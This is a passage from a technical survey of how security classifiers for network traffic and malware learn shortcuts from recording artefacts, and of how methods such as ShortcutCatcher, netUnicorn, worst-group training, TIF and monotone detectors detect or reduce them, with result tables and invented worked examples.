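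A drop in performance on independent data could also come from drift, harder attacks or different labelling. The comparison is therefore most informative when only the suspected cause changes, for example when the same malware runs on different machines in the same week. Swapping the sources of the two classes, as researchers did with Android stores and Windows packers, can give stronger evidence, because a model that relies on the source can then score well below chance.

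### ShortcutCatcher's automated search

Most of these tests require somebody to suspect a feature. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, automate the search for classifiers of encrypted traffic. Their program needs a large training set and a smaller, labelled *verification set* with the same features and classes, recorded at a different time or on a different network. It looks for features that are important to the model on the training data but reduce its accuracy on the verification data. Each round has four steps:

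1. Train the model and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
2. Rank the features by their importance to the model.
3. Remove each of the five most important features in turn, retrain, and measure verification accuracy again.
4. Permanently delete the feature whose removal gave the best result.

The program keeps deleting features even when no deletion helps, which may keep it from getting stuck on features that substitute for one another. When no features remain, it returns the version with the highest verification accuracy. That version's score on a third set of data, the check set, is the one to report.

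ShortcutCatcher examines the features a model uses most, whereas ordinary feature elimination discards those it hardly uses. With d features and k candidates per round, it trains about d(k + 1) models instead of one for each of the 2ᵈ possible subsets of features. One run of 86 rounds took about two and a half hours.

Deleting the feature also mitigates the shortcut, so the program produces a retrained model as well as a list of suspect features. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding noise to these features or swapping their values between samples, but deletion worked best.

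They tested the program on four public datasets. The verification and check sets contained later traffic, either as recorded or with forged IP addresses and TCP timestamps to imitate a different network. The table gives F1 for a random forest before and after the deletions, averaged over the classes, in per cent.

| Task | Test part of the training data | Later traffic, before | Later traffic, after | Forged traffic, before | Forged traffic, after |
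|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six services over a VPN | 53.9 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 apps, a month later | 66.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 apps, different versions | 70.5 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites | 61.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The forest improved most on the VPN data when the researchers had split the training data at random. Its F1 rose from 11.0% to 43.7%, almost four times the original score, although the paper's text describes the rise as almost threefold. Results for neural networks varied more. On forged traffic, one network's F1 rose from 2.6% to 15.8% on the website task but did not improve on the VPN task.

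On later traffic without forgery, the program helped substantially only on the VPN data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on forged traffic are partly circular, because they randomised addresses and timestamps and the program then found that models did better without them. They also describe the scores after deletion as the real performance to expect in use, which goes too far, since another model or better features might score higher.

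### What the verification data must change

The program found one artefact the researchers had not expected. In the app datasets, the TCP checksum, a number for detecting transmission errors, was among the most harmful features. The computers recording the traffic had left their network cards to calculate it, and all the packets in a flow had the same recorded value. The checksum therefore identified the flow, and because the dataset's creators had recorded one app after another, it also revealed the app.

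This discovery depended on forging the addresses, because the researchers then had to recalculate the checksums, which broke the link between checksum and app. In unaltered traffic from the same computers, the checksum could have stayed useful, and deleting it would then not have helped. ShortcutCatcher can expose an artefact only if the verification data lack it or contain it in a different form.

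The choice of data also determines what counts as a shortcut. On the website task, deleting features did not improve performance until the addresses changed. An operator whose detector will stay on one network might reasonably keep those features.

The verification set can be small, but then the result depends heavily on which samples it contains. On the forged app-version data, 25 samples, one per app, gave an average F1 of 27.1% on the check set, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points over five draws. With 200 samples, the average was 28.6% and the standard deviation 2.3 points. The VPN verification set had only 60 flows, so each flow was worth 1.7 points of accuracy. The program made many comparisons on this small set, so some deletions may reflect chance.

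The check set is not used to choose features, so the final score avoids this problem. But it contains the same forgeries as the verification set, so it cannot show how well the model would do on a network that differs in some other way.

### A worked order of tests

Suppose a company trains a detector to find office computers that have joined a botnet, a group of infected machines under one attacker's control. The harmless network flows in the data come from the company's offices, and the botnet flows come from malware on virtual machines in a laboratory. On held-out data, the detector has a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. All numbers in this example are invented.

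The team starts by writing down what should distinguish a botnet, such as regular contact with a controller, and how the two recordings differed. This takes almost no effort and produces a list of possible shortcuts: addresses, operating systems, distance from the recording point and dates.

Next the team trains a one-comparison rule on each feature. The time-to-live value alone gives 96% accuracy, so a shortcut is available. However, a surrogate tree with a fidelity of 0.99 tests the TCP window size and does not use time-to-live. The detector could be using either feature, so the team copies their values from office flows into the botnet test flows.

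| Feature replaced in the botnet flows | True-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Time-to-live | 98% |
| Window size | 97% |
| Both | 55% |

The detector uses both features, and either can substitute for the other. After the team deletes both and retrains the model, its true-positive rate on held-out data is 94%. The new model may recognise botnet behaviour, or it may rely on another artefact of the laboratory.

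To find out, the team runs the same malware on isolated office computers and records ordinary browsing on the laboratory's virtual machines, all in the same week.

| Recording | Share flagged by the original model | Share flagged by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet in the laboratory | 98% | 94% |
| Botnet on office computers | 40% | 81% |
| Browsing in the laboratory | 70% | 12% |
| Browsing on office computers | 1% | 2% |

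The original model flagged harmless browsing in the laboratory more often than real botnet traffic in the office, so it had mainly learned to recognise the laboratory. Drift cannot explain this, because the malware and the week were the same. The retrained model is much better, but it still flags six times as much harmless traffic in the laboratory as in the office, which suggests that it still relies somewhat on recognising the laboratory.

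The team can then build a new surrogate tree for the retrained model, or use the new recordings as a verification set for a search like ShortcutCatcher's. A team that already had such recordings could have started with them, since they produced the clearest result and came last only because of the cost of making them. Once the recordings have guided the choice of features, they can no longer provide an unbiased score, so the company needs another recording for the final test, preferably from a different office.

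## How such shortcuts are reduced, and how well that works

A team that finds a shortcut can collect better data, change the features, train the model differently or restrict the kind of rule it can learn. The team can also try to catch the failure after deployment.

### Collecting both classes under the same conditions

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the label and the way the data were recorded. If s is a condition such as the operating system, the network or the date, the team collects data so that

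P(s | attack) = P(s | harmless).

Knowing s alone then does not help predict the label. Combinations of conditions must not help predict it either. Suppose the attacks run on Linux in the morning and on Windows in the afternoon, and the harmless traffic does the reverse. Each system and each half of the day has equal numbers of both classes, yet the two conditions together reveal every label. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so a team has to choose which ones to balance.

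*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use the trained model to decide how to change data collection. The researchers extract a surrogate decision tree from the model with Trustee, trace any suspicious feature back to the way they collected the data, then change the collection and retrain. Their platform, netUnicorn, runs each collection from a short program, so it is easy to repeat.

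The method was tested on password guessing against a web server. The training traffic came from small computers spread around a university campus, and the test traffic came from machines in three commercial clouds. The table gives the range of F1 scores across four kinds of model, all trained on 84 features of each flow.

| Recording | Main clue in the surrogate tree | F1 on campus training data | F1 on cloud traffic |
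|---|---|---|---|
| First | Time-to-live | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Second | Server's first TCP window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Third | Packet sizes and their variation | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first recording, almost all the harmless machines had the same time-to-live value, so the models treated any other value as a sign of an attack. The researchers then used a wider mix of machines, and the models relied on the window size instead. For the third recording, they made the attack tool open a new connection for each password and added more varied harmless traffic. The features at the top of the new tree could plausibly distinguish repeated login attempts from normal use.

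The campus scores fell, but little was lost because the earlier perfect scores had depended on shortcuts. The two revisions also took little extra code, adding 10 and 20 lines to the original 80-line collection program. These counts exclude the campus network, the roughly 900 lines of reusable code behind the programs, and the time experts spent reading trees.

The cloud scores are slightly less independent than they look, because the models' poor results on cloud traffic helped the researchers decide that the window size was a shortcut. The third recording also changed both the attacks and the harmless traffic, so it does not show which change mattered more. Collecting more data in the original way did not help. When the researchers doubled the first recording, F1 on cloud traffic stayed between 0.51 and 0.57.

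Even a better recording covers only the attacks in it. When the researchers switched to another password-guessing tool, average F1 fell to 0.84. Retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both tools raised it to 0.93, but the training data then included the tool used in the test. Beltiukov and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees good performance elsewhere, and they acknowledge that generating realistic everyday traffic for a large company would take a more complex setup. Willinger and colleagues later proposed the same loop as a remedy across networking research, but three of netUnicorn's four developers helped write that editorial, so it is not independent support.

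Varying the training data can also reduce some errors while causing others. When Aghakhani and colleagues replaced unpacked programs with packed ones in the harmless training data, their detector raised more false alarms on unpacked programs. A team therefore needs to add the missing cases while keeping enough of the common ones.

### Splitting by source, user and time

Dividing existing data more carefully takes less work than recording new data. Putting all the data from each network flow, user session or app store in either the training set or the test set makes it harder for a model to pass the test with a shortcut. A team that chooses features and models by their scores on such a test is less likely to choose ones that rely on information leaked between the two sets, although the split itself does not fix the model.

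Splitting the data by one property prevents only the leaks tied to that property. Roy and Minu's split by capture, for example, did not stop their models from using timestamps. Preparing the data can also leak information about the test set. Arp and colleagues often found that researchers had computed word weights or other numerical representations over the whole dataset, including the test part. They advise setting the test data aside at the start and storing them separately until the final evaluation.

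When no available source represents the real mix of attacks and harmless activity, Arp and colleagues suggest building several datasets, each with a different estimate of that mix, and analysing them separately. They warn against pooling incompatible sources. Separate analyses produce a range of scores, which is harder to summarise than one number but shows how much the result depends on the choice of data.

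### Removing or randomising features

Removing an artefact works best when it is easy to isolate, as in the code-authorship experiment. Deleting unused template code only from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. When Arp and colleagues also deleted it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy fell by only 6% to 7%. Retraining worked because other habits, such as layout and the use of syntax, distinguish programmers. They kept any template code that a program used, so the remaining accuracy may still depend partly on templates.

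Whether the lost 6% to 7% was worth keeping depends on the purpose. An investigator trying to link several programs to one author could reasonably treat a shared template as evidence, although anyone can copy a template to frame somebody else. In a study of coding style, the template is an artefact. Whether to delete IP addresses from a website classifier also depends on the classifier's purpose.

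Removing a suspicious feature works less well when other features carry the same signal. In the netUnicorn experiment, the researchers tried deleting the suspicious feature or adding noise to it, as alternatives to collecting new traffic. The table gives F1 scores on cloud traffic.

| Training data | Neural network | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest | TabNet (neural network for tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
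| First recording | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Time-to-live deleted | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Noise added to time-to-live | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Second recording | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Window size deleted | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Noise added to window size | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Third recording | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.95 for the random forest on the third recording.)

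Deleting the window size brought the plain neural network close to the score it reached with new data, but both tree-based models did slightly worse, probably because they had learned a substitute for it. Beltiukov and colleagues write that the alternatives to new data performed poorly throughout, but this overlooks the two neural networks. A safer conclusion from these mixed results is that deletion is unreliable, so a team needs to test each deletion on independent data, as ShortcutCatcher does.

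The experiment is a weak test of randomising the window size because the researchers changed it by at most five, although the field can hold values up to 65,535 and the surrogate tree had split it at 504. Such small changes leave most of the difference between the classes in place. To remove the signal, a team can replace the value in every sample with one drawn from the same distribution for both classes. For packet timestamps and similar fields, the team can keep only the differences between successive values.

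### Training for the worst group

Changing what training optimises can help even when the data stay the same, as the sparse rewards did for some network-defence agents. An ordinary classifier minimises its average error over all training samples, so it can ignore a small group for which the shortcut fails. The *worst-group objective* minimises the error in whichever group has the highest:

min_f max_g R_g(f),

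where f is the model and R_g(f) is its average loss on group g. A team might define the groups by label and place of recording. In this invented example, one rule flags everything from the laboratory, and the other examines what a connection does.

| Group | Training samples | Error of the location rule | Error of the behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the laboratory | 950 | 0% | 8% |
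| Attacks in the office | 50 | 100% | 8% |
| Harmless traffic in the laboratory | 50 | 100% | 8% |
| Harmless traffic in the office | 950 | 0% | 8% |
| Average over all samples | 2,000 | 5% | 8% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 8% |

Minimising average error selects the location rule, which has 5% average error on data like the training set, against 8% for the behaviour rule. Minimising worst-group error selects the behaviour rule. The team should make up the extra three percentage points of error as soon as attacks begin to come from the office.

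The method requires the team to know which groups matter and to have some samples from each, so it cannot help if nobody recorded harmless traffic in the laboratory. It can also fail if a large network memorises the 100 samples that contradict the location rule, because training error would then fall to zero in every group while the shortcut remained.

### Training for stability over time

Other methods look for a rule that holds equally well in several *environments*, such as different networks or months. Let φ(x) be the numbers a network computes from an input x, and let y be 1 for malware and 0 otherwise. The method seeks a φ for which

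E[y | φ(x), e] = E[y | φ(x), e′] for all environments e and e′.

The same φ(x) should mean the same probability of malware everywhere. If 80% of apps that use a certain function are malware in January and 40% are in June, that function alone fails the condition. A function for which the share is 60% in both months meets it, although it is less informative than the first was in January.

Training cannot usually enforce this exactly, so it adds a penalty:

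min_f Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · penalty.

Here Rₑ(f) is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for stability. One common penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment changes when the model's output is scaled slightly up or down. A large value means that the best final classifier for that environment differs from the best one for the others.

In *TIF*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to Android malware by treating each month as an environment. Their method also uses contrastive learning to give each class several reference points, because malware families differ too much for one to represent them all. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later years. The table gives area under time for F1. DeepDrebin is an ordinary neural network that uses Drebin's features. The last column shows the linear Drebin model with a rival method that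 limits the influence of features whose usefulness changes over time.

| Test year | DeepDrebin | TIF without the stability step | Full TIF | Linear model with limits on unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.824 |
| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.717 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.726 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.716 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.662 |

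TIF beat DeepDrebin in every year, but the third column shows that much of the gain came from the contrastive part. The stability step contributed 0.015 of the 0.069 gain in 2015, about half of the gain in 2017 and 2019, and nothing in 2021. In 2015 the simpler method scored below the unmodified linear model (0.824 against 0.858), but by 2021 it nearly matched TIF. A detector retrained every year would benefit more from TIF, because the early years matter most.

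The choice of environments also determines which shortcuts the method can remove. TIF divides apps by date. If most malware came from Chinese stores in every month, the link between store and label would be stable over time and so satisfy the condition. Removing this shortcut would require environments in which the link differs.

Zheng and colleagues excluded attackers who adapt to the detector. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested TIF against such attackers, using 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024. Without an attack, TIF's F1 was 39.6%, compared with 37.5% for DeepDrebin. This smaller gain may be due to the monthly retraining in the test, which leaves less drift for TIF to handle. When an attacker who knew the model added code from harmless apps to malware, TIF missed all the malware it had previously detected.

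Monthly retraining on the altered apps did not help TIF much either. Its F1 was then 1.9%, compared with 17.4% for DeepDrebin. Cavallaro also helped develop TIF, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the poor result. A feature can stay informative for years because nobody has tried to fake it, and training for stability over time cannot distinguish such a feature from one that malware needs to work.

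### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A *monotone classifier* blocks this kind of disguise by design. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. The classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′),

where a higher score means more suspicious. If features count things in a file, adding content can raise the malware score or leave it alone but can never lower it.

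Suppose feature a is the number of functions that read other programs' memory, and feature b is the number of text fragments from a popular game. An ordinary linear model might use the score 3a − 0.5b and flag anything that scores at least 1. A monotone model cannot give b a negative weight, so it might use 3a instead.

| Program | a | b | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password stealer | 1 | 0 | 3 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) |
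| Password stealer with added game text | 1 | 10 | −2 (passed) | 3 (flagged) |
| Game that checks for cheating tools | 1 | 10 | −2 (passed) | 3 (flagged) |

The second row is the trick that worked against Cylance's detector. The third row shows the drawback of the monotone model. The game and the disguised password stealer have identical features, so any model that sees only these two features must classify them the same way. The ordinary model lets both through, while the monotone model catches the password stealer but also wrongly flags the game.

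A robust detector needs suitable features as well as a suitable classifier. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that an attacker can't lower a program's score if two conditions hold. The first is that the features φ satisfy φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever the attacker can change program P into P′. The second is that the classifier f is monotone. Then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so a program that was above the alarm threshold stays above it.

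Many common features fail the first condition. A histogram records the share of each byte value in a file's text, and adding other bytes lowers that share without removing anything. Replacing a system function with an equivalent one also lowers the original function's count. Gimenez and colleagues suggest counting equivalent functions together, so that swapping one for another leaves the total unchanged.

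Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, applied monotonic models to logs of running programs so that harmless-looking activity could not lower a program's malware score. The main obstacle has been reduced accuracy. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), requiring monotonicity lowered an earlier classifier's detection rate by 13% in tests over time.

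Herzog and colleagues measured the loss in detection performance for several kinds of Android malware detector. They trained the models on apps from 2021, updated them monthly and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. In the attack, an attacker who knew the model inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious app, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The researchers simulated the insertions by applying each piece's known effects to the apps' features, without rebuilding the apps. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

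| Kind of model | Ordinary version, no attack | Ordinary version, under attack | Monotone version, with or without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

No monotone model missed altered malware that it had detected in its original form. But a model can have this guarantee and still be useless. Flagging every app would give an F1 of about 17% on this data, which is higher than the monotone neural network's score.

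MalSets, the researchers' own detector, loses less. It converts every text feature s of an app, including any it has never encountered, into a list of numbers φ(s). For each position j in the list, it keeps only the largest value among the app's set of features S, then adds these up with weights that cannot be negative:

rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s) over all s in S, score = Σ wⱼrⱼ(S) + b, with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

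Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score cannot fall. Only the final weights need the restriction, so φ can still learn complicated patterns.

The monotone version scores 9.7 points lower than the ordinary version when nobody attacks, and only 1.7 points higher under the attack in the table. Its advantage grows to 8.1 points if attackers also make their apps look harmless enough to avoid selection for expert labelling. An operator who rarely faces such attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary version or use both.

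The guarantee covers only added content. An attacker may still succeed by hiding or removing malicious features, and poisoned training data can still mislead the model. Monotonicity stops a model from using a shortcut, such as a link to Google's store, as evidence of safety. But the model can still use a shortcut as evidence of malware, for example by flagging every packed program.

### Checks after deployment

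The benefits of staged deployment are harder to quantify. Arp and colleagues recommend deploying a research system where ethics and privacy allow, because real traffic can reveal problems that do not appear in the laboratory. They do not measure how many failures this prevents.

A cautious company would first run the detector on live data and send its alarms only to the developers. This exposes false alarms before they disrupt anyone's work and lets the company set the threshold on real traffic. Arp and colleagues note that a threshold chosen on test data may give a different balance of errors in practice. The company can then try the detector in a few offices or with a few customers before using it everywhere. Missed attacks are harder to count because nobody knows about them, so the company should also stage some attacks from ordinary employees' computers.

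Analysts can label a sample of new cases for retraining. In the Android test, they would have labelled the 400 apps each month about which the detector was least certain, or roughly one app in twelve. The benefit varied greatly. Without altered apps in the updates, the strongest attack evaded DeepDrebin every time. With them, its success rate fell to 55%, but it stayed at 100% against the linear Drebin model and 97% against TIF. (The two success rates average the months slightly differently.)

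Reviewing only uncertain cases can miss a shortcut, because a model may be certain and wrong. A random sample of cases the detector passed avoids this bias but needs to be large. If a share p of those cases are attacks, the chance of finding at least one among n random cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of 400 cases has a 98% chance of including at least one attack if one case in 100 is an attack, but only a 33% chance if one in 1,000 is. A company where attacks are rare will therefore learn more from staged ones.

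Better training can reduce analysts' labelling work. From 2015 to 2021, TIF needed 38 updates and a rival method needed 65, a saving of 2,700 labels at 100 labels per update. However, Zheng and colleagues triggered an update whenever F1 fell below 0.90, and a company cannot calculate F1 without labels for the new apps. They acknowledge this and suggest using the model's uncertainty to decide when to update.

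A company can also monitor the features on which its detector depends most. Comparing their values with those in the training data requires no labels and could reveal, for instance, that a new router has changed every time-to-live value. With some labelled cases, the company can also check whether a feature still distinguishes attacks. Zheng and colleagues used a suitable measure in their research,

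contribution = |share of malware with the feature − share of harmless apps with it| × importance to the model.

Suppose a function appears in 60% of malware and 10% of harmless apps, and its importance is 0.2. Its contribution is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10. If the shares a year later are 15% and 12%, its contribution falls to 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.12) = 0.006. The model still gives the function the same weight, although it is now little help in telling malware from harmless apps.

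Such monitoring detects change, so it can miss a shortcut that nobody has exploited yet. Cylance's reliance on game text, for example, may have been unexploited before Skylight published its attack.
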